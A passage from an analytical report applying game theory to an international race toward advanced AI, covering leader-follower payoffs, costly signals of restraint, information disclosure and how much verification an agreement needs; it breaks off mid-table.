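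Side payments could narrow the gap between the two freezes. The leader might keep its lead and in return give the follower access to its frozen models, or a larger share of new chips for uses other than frontier training. There is some demand for this kind of exchange. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the Shanghai organization's objectives.

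But a government may also refuse a generous share because it fears that its rival will use a larger one to coerce it later. Fearon calls this a relative-gains problem and treats it as a commitment problem, because it arises when the stronger side can't promise not to exploit its future strength. Better terms solve it only if some division of the benefits preserves the present balance of power. Such a division could be difficult to find for compute, because even if each side's share of chips stayed the same, one side might progress faster by using its chips better.

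### Is distribution or enforcement the main obstacle?

The record of actual negotiations suggests that disagreement over terms is a bigger obstacle than fear of cheating. Fearon finds that trade rounds repeatedly stalled over who would make the last concessions, while cheating was a minor concern. One of these, the Kennedy Round, ended in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the SALT I talks on strategic arms, which produced agreements in 1972, satellites had made monitoring feasible, and the main obstacles were disagreements over the number and placement of missile defences, which missiles would count, and the relative levels allowed.

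Fearon points out a bias in this evidence. Governments have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable, so scholars mostly study negotiations in which enforcement already seemed possible. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom add that governments may choose shallow agreements because they could not enforce deeper ones. A good record of compliance with shallow agreements would then be weak evidence that governments would comply with a deep one.

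To reduce the bias, Fearon looks at arms control over two decades, including the years without serious talks. He finds some evidence that poor monitoring prevented serious bargaining in the 1950s, but he thinks the dispute over terms mattered more, because Dulles and others would have continued the arms race even with better monitoring. That judgement depends on how much weight one gives their private reasoning, and one rivalry can't settle the general question.

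For AI, whether the main obstacle is agreeing on a rule or enforcing it probably depends on the kind of agreement. States would gain less by cheating on common tests and reporting rules than by cheating on a halt, so the choice of standard and forum may already be the main obstacle to such rules. For a halt, enforcement probably comes first. Fearon's model predicts vague commitments where governments doubt that they could enforce precise ones, and the proposed Manchester Compact consists of broad principles with no capability limit. But a leader holding out for better terms might also favour broad principles. Fearon suggests asking whether governments believe that weak enforcement is preventing a valuable agreement, and whether they are working to strengthen enforcement. A government that wanted a halt and feared only cheating would be investing heavily in verification.

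His model may also make enforcement look easier than it would be for AI. It relies on repeated play, which a decisive secret advance would end. Better terms could reduce the temptation to cheat, but they could not protect states that discovered a breakout too late.

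## How does being ahead or behind change the game?

A state that expects to win a race has less to gain by cutting corners than a state that expects to lose it. The leader and the follower can therefore face different games at the same time, even if they agree completely about the danger. A label such as "prisoner's dilemma" may fit only one of them.

### A model with a leader and a follower

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues give each of two states a choice between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racer wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. One of the two always wins. The rest depends on four quantities:

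- Δ, the capability gap, is the size of the leader's lead.
- W, the winner's advantage, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale, so at C = 2 a catastrophe is worth −2.
- σ is uncertainty. When it is low, the more capable state nearly always wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead. At σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives it a 73% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on that rival. A follower that starts 0.1 behind and races alone therefore ends up 0.05 ahead, which raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%.

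Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, let *s* be a racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.85), and let *B* = (1 − *s*) / σ. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*q* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

C ≥ *s*W(*e*^*B* − 1)*q* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

The same formulas apply to both states, and being ahead or behind matters only through *q*. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds for C are about 5.2*q* − 1 and 19.7*q* − 1. A state has stag hunt preferences if C lies between them. Racing is dominant if C is below the lower threshold, and pausing is dominant if C is above the higher one.

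Take C = 2 and a lead of 0.1. The leader's *q* is 0.27, so its thresholds are 0.4 and 4.3, and it is in a stag hunt. The follower's *q* is 0.73, which gives thresholds of 2.8 and 13.4, so racing is its dominant strategy. The full payoffs are:

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | Stag hunt |
| **Follower** | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.07 | −0.20 | Prisoner's dilemma |

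Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both states would be better off pausing, just as when a worried state faces an unworried rival.

### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible combinations by their equilibria. In "safe harmony" the only equilibrium is for both to pause, and in "preemption" it is for both to race. "Trust" has both of these equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give:

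| Lead | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preemption | Trust | Trust |
| 0.1 | Preemption | Preemption | Trust |
| 0.2 | Preemption | Subversion | Safe harmony |
| 0.3 | Subversion | Subversion | Safe harmony |

The first column shows why a close race favours preemption. A leader that is barely ahead would probably lose to a rival that raced alone, so it can't risk pausing. As its lead grows, *q* falls, which lowers both of the leader's thresholds until it can risk pausing whatever the follower does. At C = 1 this happens at a lead of about 0.22.

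In the middle column, where C = 2, level rivals are in a stag hunt, and a lead of only 0.03 is enough to end it. As the lead grows, the leader's *q* falls and the follower's rises, so the follower has more reason to gamble even as caution becomes easier for the leader. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when states are level, but in their formulas this is true only of the leader.

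*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a similar result in a different way. Two states learn about a technology over time, and each decides when to deploy it and how many safety precautions to skip. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it takes the risk while still behind, so the shared risk falls when it catches up. A government that widens its lead, for example by denying its rival advanced chips, could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two states are and how far behind the rival already was.

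A follower that is far behind matters less than the table suggests. At C = 2 and a lead of 0.5, racing is still the follower's dominant strategy, but racing gains it less than 1% of the prize. The model leaves out the cost of racing, and if that cost were at all serious, the follower would do better to give up. Even if it raced, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.4%, compared with 6% at a lead of 0.2 and 15% when both states race.

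These figures assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, and find that the danger grows as they matter more relative to the winner's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that the danger comes only from the most advanced technology. On that assumption, a follower adds no danger while it is behind, so fear of disaster gives it no reason to stop before it catches up. Until then, only the leader's restraint makes anyone safer.

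### Is the risk 15%, and are there only two choices?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These opinions concern advanced AI in general, but the model requires the difference in risk between racing and pausing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a 25% to 75% chance of catastrophe for development at full speed. These figures are also assumptions, and the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the 75% case, restraining research under a common rule still leaves a 4% chance of catastrophe.

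Which game the states face depends heavily on the risk figure used. In the worked example, C = 2 and the lead is 0.1. If the speed gained by racing stays at 0.15 and only the risk changes, both states are in a stag hunt once the risk passes about 19%, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium above 24%. Even Gan's lowest figure for the risk is high enough to end the race.

The other assumptions matter nearly as much. Lowering W to 0.7 turns the same example from preemption into trust, and doubling σ to 0.2 turns it into safe harmony. One state always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formula, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner, although they interpret it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

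They acknowledge that governments have more than two options. A state could, for example, continue development but spend more on safety, which they expect would be rational in a narrow range of conditions. A wider choice could also make matters worse. Suppose that each state in the worked example can choose any level of risk, and that each percentage point of risk adds 0.01 to its speed. The follower's best response to a fully careful leader is to accept a risk of about 12%. The leader then cuts its own precautions, the follower responds, and they settle at about 34% for the leader and 40% for the follower. The two-option version prevents this by capping the risk at 15%.

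Like the RAND model, this model doesn't let both states truly halt, so a follower that pauses accepts a 73% chance of losing. Suppose instead that restraint means nobody builds advanced AI, that each state values that outcome at 0.7, and that a state that breaks the halt is sure to win. T is then 0.55 and S is −0.3 for both states, while P stays at 0.32 for the leader and −0.07 for the follower. Both states now face a stag hunt, with an assurance threshold of 81% for the leader and 60% for the follower. The follower is more willing to halt because a race is worse for it, and it would be more willing still if it could use the halt to catch up.

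The list of options also leaves out preventive action. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that some leaders may take such action when a rival threatens to gain a monopoly on power.

### What people did when they fell behind

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how race position affects people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online research platform. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

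Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of its choices that had been unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

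A single round pays T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock, but the accumulated risk changes the game. Two players who always choose safety can each expect 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59. Two who never do can expect 68(1 − *p*), where *p* is the maximum risk. Mutual safety is therefore better once *p* exceeds about 13%. If each player had to choose one policy for the whole race, the three groups would face these payoffs:

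| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma between 13% and 51%, and safety would be the dominant strategy above 92%. An observer who looked only at single rounds would call all of these cases deadlocks. Observers could make the same mistake with AI, where each new model may bring its developer a clear profit while the danger builds up across many models.

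From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others, a small response to a very large change in risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, the assurance threshold in the table's game is only 3%.

Real players could change their minds during the race, which explains part of the difference. Always choosing safety is not an equilibrium once players can react to each other, because a rival can make one unsafe choice, win by half a step and run very little risk. At 90%, the equilibrium strategy is to start safely and then copy the opponent. A player who does this against an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind and avoids the risk, because only winners can suffer the setback. A country that falls behind in a real AI race can't avoid the risk this way, because a loss of control would harm the losers too.

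The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. After a player chose safety, the odds that they would make an unsafe choice in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just made an unsafe choice. The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. After both players chose safety, being one step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but this was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and only in the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. If the player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, the same estimates imply that a lead *raises* the odds by about 19%.

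The results supported neither of the hypotheses registered in advance. Behaviour did not differ between 60% and 90%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings on imitation and position came from later exploration of the data. Players took the lead partly by choosing unsafe development, so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put them ahead.

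Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as the players and found no common response to position. In races with three to five players, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions described its company's executive as tolerant of risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. In a separate test in the same paper, another small model could recite the rules but often lost track of the race. These choices may therefore not reflect strategy, but they do show that being behind need not push every player in the same direction.

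### What could the leader offer?

In the worked example, if the leader shows restraint, the follower does only 0.07 better by racing than by showing restraint too. The leader does 0.41 better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing, so it can give up part of that gain to secure the follower's cooperation. If it gave the follower 0.15 for as long as both paused, both states would be in a stag hunt, with an assurance threshold of about 64% for the leader and 63% for the follower.

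The follower may doubt that the leader would keep paying once it was safely ahead. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that instead of paying, the leader share other discoveries with a follower that gives up one kind of technology. This keeps the follower able to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. When the prize is large, however, such a bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a follower far behind can't convincingly threaten to race, while a leader only just ahead can't share much without losing its lead.

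Even a generous leader may fear for its position. If it is only slightly ahead, a follower that secretly breaks a pause could overtake it. A large lead reduces that fear but also reduces the follower's share of whatever comes after the pause.

### States with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company or laboratory that could win the race, so they share the danger with no chance of the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' payoffs, such a state would get 1 − W if the winner's AI was safe and −C if it was not. With W = 1 and C = 2, its expected payoff is 0 if the two leading states pause and −0.3 if they race. It therefore wants both leaders to hold back, whatever the gap between them, but it has no frontier programme of its own to restrain.

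*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that these "middle powers" have little chance of competing and, acting alone, can't press a superpower to stop. It describes a tempting alternative, the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with one superpower and hopes it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war with its rival. In the worked example, a patron with a lead of 0.1 has a 62% chance of winning a mutual race without a catastrophe. That figure doesn't include the risk of war or of later mistreatment by the patron.

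Some countries that are behind have resources to bargain with. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to gain access to advanced American models and a place in the American network of data centres. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that countries without frontier systems still have much influence over how AI affects people's lives.

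Joining a side also changes what a country should want from the race. An ally that cares only about the leader winning safely still prefers mutual restraint, which raises the chance of that outcome from 62% to 73%. But if the follower will race anyway, the ally wants the leader to race too, because pausing would cut the chance to 38%. A neutral state would still want the leader to pause in that case, because pausing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 15% to about 9%.

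## How can a state show that it would honour restraint?

A leading state that offers to pay for restraint needs its rival to believe it, and so does a trailing state that promises not to use a pause to catch up. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a government that plans to break it can make the same promise just as easily. Two states may therefore race even though both want mutual restraint, since neither can tell whether the other's promise is sincere.

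In the RAND example (A = 10, B = 2, *x* = 0.3), a government's promise to match its rival's restraint may be sincere or insincere, depending on how much it fears catastrophe. A government that fears catastrophe (*c* = 3) is sincere, because it prefers mutual restraint (6) to racing alone (4.6). One that sees little danger (*c* = 1) is insincere, because it would race for 6.6 once its rival held back. The sincere government will hold back only if it is at least 53% sure that its rival is sincere too (the assurance threshold).

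### Kydd's theory of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side is sincere. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that states can build trust with costly signals, which are actions that a sincere state will take and an insincere one won't. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more than untrustworthy ones for mutual cooperation. He applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

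Suppose a gesture reduces the sender's payoff but, if convincing, leads a sincere rival to hold back. Convincing the rival raises a sincere sender's payoff by 3, from 3 under mutual racing to 6 under mutual restraint. It raises an insincere sender's payoff by only 1.6, from 5 under mutual racing to 6.6 when it races and the rival holds back. If making the gesture means a loss of 2, it is therefore worthwhile only for a sincere state. With a loss of 1, both kinds of state would make it and the rival would learn nothing, and with a loss of 4, neither would make it.

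In the RAND model, the sincere state gains *c*, which represents its fear, and the insincere state gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the value of a head start in the race. A gesture can distinguish the two only if the sincere state's fear is greater than the value of a head start. The same condition gives the sincere state the preferences of a stag hunt.

The sender gains nothing if its rival is insincere. If the two states have to decide at the same time, and each thinks the other is 50% likely to be sincere, the range of useful sacrifices falls to between 0.8 and 1.5. States that trust each other less have to begin with smaller sacrifices.

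Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a fuller version of Kydd's model, in which the gesture is a small trial of restraint itself. The states play the same game twice, with different stakes in the first round. An insincere state that behaves well in the trial gives up the profit from racing, and makes it back later only if it has fooled a sincere rival. A sincere state risks being exploited in the trial, but it has more to gain afterwards. For the two governments above, the model gives these limits, with the size of the trial as a share of the main round:

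| Chance that the rival is sincere | Smallest trial that an insincere state wouldn't fake | Largest trial that a sincere state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% |
| 25% | 30% | 88% |

The range narrows as trust falls, but it never closes.

### Do people build trust this way?

Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that in practice there are gestures that a sincere state can risk and an insincere one can't. In what they call the "Goldilocks problem", a convincing gesture is too dangerous even for a sincere state when states feel threatened, and when they feel safe, an insincere state can risk it too. This objection fails in Kydd's model, where states are rational and know the payoffs, but real decision-makers might still misjudge the stakes or ignore the signal.

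Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each player knew their own type and the chance (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) that their partner was sincere. The stakes in the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those in the second.

The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Sincere players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round mattered least, but nearly 85% when it mattered most. In the second round, pairs of sincere players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

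But the players cooperated much less than the model predicted. When initial trust was one-third, pairs of sincere players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes, including some at which the model predicts complete success. These players risked two dollars or less per round and knew the exact odds. Governments would risk more and have less information, but they could repeat the trial many times, which the players could not.

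### When a costly gesture proves nothing

The example assumes that both kinds of state lose the same amount by making the gesture. Suppose a sincere state loses 2 by closing a large AI project, but an insincere one loses only 1 because it has a secret replacement. Both would close the project, so the rival would learn nothing. The gesture helps the rival distinguish them when the sincere state loses less than the insincere one. For example, a government that considers a project dangerous loses less by slowing it than one that sees only the benefits.

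A gesture can also weaken the sender too much. Suppose it raises the chance that a rival racing alone would win from 70% to 90%. At *c* = 3, the rival's T rises from 4.6 to 6.2, which is more than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint. Even a sincere rival would then have a reason to exploit the sender, although the gesture has proved the sender's good intentions.

A different problem is that a very large prize can make spending an unreliable sign of restraint. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it alone had such AI. They argue that spending money or effort could not do this, because an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack. The aggressive state also gets the chance to dominate everyone later, so it would match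 whatever the peaceful state spent and wait. In the running example, an insincere state would do this once it values winning at more than 17, because its gain from being trusted then exceeds the sincere state's gain of 3.

Patell and Guest add that AI could make a state so rich and powerful that a cost which seems heavy today would no longer matter to it. The state's intentions could also change if a new government took office, or if the old one became more ambitious as dominance came within reach. Even an honest signal would then be poor evidence of what the state would do later.

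Patell and Guest see more potential in penalties that a state would face only if it broke its word. Voters or allies might punish a leader who broke a public promise, but voters may not object if breaking it benefits them, and a dominant state may not need allies. They also consider placing AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment.

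In the running example, if a state forfeits a deposit worth more than 0.6 by racing against a restrained rival, even the insincere government prefers mutual restraint, and a sincere government loses nothing. If winning were worth 20 to the insincere government, however, the deposit would have to exceed 2.6. A state with a decisive advantage might also take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a scheme today.

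A state may not need to reassure its rivals completely, though. Rivals are unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would abuse that advantage. Patell and Guest think that a modest increase in confidence could be enough to prevent a preventive attack. A modest increase could also be enough for restraint in the RAND example, where a rival whose trust is at 50% needs only a little more to reach 53%.

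### Which signals could governments send about AI?

Statements of support are the easiest signals for a state to give. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the American president and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A government with no intention of slowing down could also sign it. In the same month, September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", the kind of slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh model. Fudenberg and Koh report that other company heads backed him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools this would need. The appeal is some evidence of what these people want, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

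Other measures cost more, though an insincere state could still afford several of them:

| Signal | Main cost to the sender | Who sees it | Could an insincere state afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety tests | Rivals learn how advanced its AI is | Everyone | Usually, because it chooses what to publish |
| Sharing safety research | Small, unless the research also improves capabilities | Whoever receives it | Yes |
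| Admitting inspectors | Loss of secrets, and exposure to sabotage | The rival government | Only if it can race at a hidden site |
| Limiting its own largest projects | Lost progress | Intelligence services, in part | For a short time |
| Relaxing export controls | Part of its lead | Everyone | Yes, if it wants the sales |
| Tightening export controls | Lost sales | Everyone | Yes, because it helps it win |

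In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory whose tests find a dangerous capability in its own AI. If it publishes the evidence, others can protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. In the model, advanced laboratories lose most when a competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

Suppose that 60% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that a competitor speeds up only if it thinks a warning is at least 50% likely to come from one of them. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1. If publishing is worth 2 to a laboratory, before subtracting this loss and the effort of preparing the report, half of all warnings make the competitor speed up. If a subsidy raises that value to 3, laboratories publish 50% more warnings, but three-quarters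 of all warnings now make the competitor speed up. Adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to do so.

Ding's model concerns companies, but governments would face the same difficulty. Test results are also better evidence of danger than of intentions, though they could still help by convincing an unworried rival of the danger, which would make the game a stag hunt again.

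Sharing safety research reveals little about a state's intentions, because even a state determined to win the race would benefit if its rival's AI stayed under control. The recipient might also use better safety methods to develop AI faster. Sharing research that also improves capabilities would be more convincing because the sender would give up more, but it would also strengthen a rival that decided to race.

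Inspections are more demanding. A state that planned to cheat at a declared site could not easily admit inspectors there, but Patell and Guest point out that its rival must also believe that no undeclared system exists. An honest state also has reasons to refuse inspections. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that costly signals create tensions between transparency and security. Showing a rival how data centres work could be dangerous if the rival might sabotage them.

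Limiting one's own largest projects comes closest to Kydd's trial of restraint. A sincere state should also lose less by it than an insincere one, because the sincere state considers rapid progress dangerous. The two governments could each hold back one large training run before agreeing to stop them all. But a state might offer to cancel a run it had already decided to abandon, or move the chips to another project, so the rival would need some idea of what the state had given up. A company's decision to slow down might also count as a signal. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

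Export controls make poor signals of sincerity. If the United States sold China more advanced chips, it would give up part of its lead, but this would be hardest for a government that feared a race, because it would worry most about supplying a competitor. A government that saw little danger might sell the chips just for the revenue. Tightening the controls might give a sincere leader time to slow down, but a leader that only wanted to win would tighten them too, so China would have little reason to find it reassuring.

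### Knowing how strong the rival is

A state can know exactly what its rival wants without knowing how far ahead the rival is. Albert Einstein had no doubts about German intentions during the Second World War, but he was wrong about German capabilities. He had urged the American government to work on the atomic bomb, and later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

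Emery-Xu and colleagues study this second kind of uncertainty. They add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each state trades safety for performance. The odds of winning follow Roussel and colleagues' formula, with 1/σ replaced by *m*, which measures how strongly performance decides the race. A state that leads by 0.5 in performance wins 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and 99% of the time at *m* = 10.

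Like Armstrong and colleagues, they compare states that know neither side's capability (absent information), only their own (private) or both sides' (public). Absent information is never more dangerous than private information, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. In their main example, with high enmity, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once *m* passes about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time.

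When information is private, the danger comes from weak states, which take risks because they fear that their rival is stronger, even if it is just as weak. When information is public, it comes instead from states that know their capabilities are close. If the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, a leader whose capability is only 0.09 above its rival's chooses a safety level of 10%, while one that is 0.9 above takes full precautions. Close rivals quickly become more careful as luck becomes more important, because they gain less by cutting corners.

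Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| **Public information** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the missile race. But openness sped up the space race. The public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was slightly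 behind, and accelerated a satellite programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent.

These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination and the cases differ in many other ways. In the model, states also can't choose what to disclose, and both know how decisive the race is. Two governments that disagreed about whether a small lead in AI would be decisive could react very differently to the same disclosure.

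Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that telling a close rival about one's progress in AI is dangerous if both sides think a small lead will decide the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to slow down together, because each can build a larger lead before the other responds. Both results can hold because the firms can react to each other over time, while the states in the first model choose once and have no agreement to protect. Openness about capabilities can therefore intensify a race before rivals agree to restraint, but help them keep the agreement afterwards.

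This affects the order in which governments should share information. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities, as groundwork for a later system of verification. Sharing locations first looks safer. A list of sites would give a saboteur some help, but large data centres are hard to hide, and the list would reveal much less than a capability update about how close the race is.

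## How much verification does restraint need?

Exchanging lists of data centres would be a small step towards verification, or checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. How much checking they need depends on which game they are in, because detecting cheating helps only if it leads someone to act differently.

### What detection does in each game

Suppose two states have agreed to restraint, and one secretly breaks the agreement by racing. Let *d* be the probability that the other discovers this in time to race too. If it does, the state that broke the agreement gets P instead of T, and its rival gets P instead of S.

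In a prisoner's dilemma, detection makes punishment possible. If a breakout is detected with probability *d*, it yields *d*P + (1 − *d*)T on average, so a state does better to comply if *d* is above (T − R) / (T − P). In the RAND example with *c* = 1 (T = 6.6, R = 6, P = 5), that threshold is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%.

Detection assures a stag hunter by reducing its loss if it restrains and its rival does not. It doesn't need the threat of punishment, because it has no wish to exploit a restrained rival. In the RAND stag hunt with *c* = 3, a 50% chance of timely detection raises S from 1.4 to 2.2 and lowers T from 4.6 to 3.8. The assurance threshold therefore falls from 53% to 27%.

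Detecting violations helps much less in the other games. In chicken, a state that discovers its rival racing still prefers to hold back, so the rival goes unpunished unless the state can threaten something other than racing, such as sabotage. In pure coordination, no state gains by breaking the agreed rule, and in deadlock there is no agreement to monitor.

### How much detection deters a breakout?

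Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much verification restraint needs when two states, a leader and a follower, pause frontier development while continuing safety research. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control of the future is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out successfully. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

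| | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **R** | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| **P** | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **S** | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. (Gan uses different letters, with C for mutual restraint and R for mutual racing.) Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the method, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

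Monitors discover a breakout at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months a state has to detect and answer a breakout before it succeeds. The probability that no finding arrives in that time is *e*^(−*mw*), so complying is at least as good as breaking out when

*e*^(−*mw*) × (T − P) ≤ R − P.

Taking logarithms gives the lowest rate that deters:

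*m* = ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / *w*.

Here the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the states need 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to notice a breakout and would have only a 32% chance of noticing it within the window.

A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a state from breaking out because the state has more to lose than to gain. Its payoff is 0.7 higher than under compliance if it succeeds, and 1.5 lower if it is discovered. At 32%, the expected gain and loss balance, so a government that cares about its average payoff has no reason to try.

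But if the rival tried to break out anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring at this level therefore works mainly by deterrence, which could fail if the rival values control more than anyone realized or overrates its ability to hide. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence.

### What will the states pay?

In Gan's example, monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month lowers each state's payoff by 27*m*. Each state gains R − P, or 1.5, from the agreement, so the highest rate both will accept is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time. States that wanted to stop breakouts reliably, and not only deter them, would need more monitoring than they would accept.

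An agreement is supportable, meaning that both states can accept it and comply in equilibrium, if the rate that deters is no higher than the rate they will pay for. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium too. Monitoring has lowered the average payoff from a breakout to R or below, but a state that restrains against a racing rival still does worse than one that races, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Applying the formula for the assurance threshold to Gan's payoffs shows what extra monitoring buys:

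| Chance of timely detection | Monitoring cost per state | Payoff from the agreement | Assurance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.86 | 1.64 | 100% |
| 40% | 1.15 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 49% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 36% |

At the lowest level of verification that deters cheating, a state complies only if it is certain that its rival will. Two states that don't fully trust each other therefore need more verification, which reduces the benefits of restraint. In the last row, restraint is no better than mutual racing, because both yield 1.0.

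### Why an agreement has a clock

Gan's main result is that such an agreement becomes harder to support over time, even if both states keep it perfectly. A pause freezes capabilities but not compute, which doubles every six months in his model. A follower that breaks out late in the pause starts from the same capability as one that breaks out early, but with more compute, so it catches up sooner.

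The follower begins six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source dries up as the gap closes. After two years of compliance it would need less than half as long:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from the agreement |
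|---|---|---|---|
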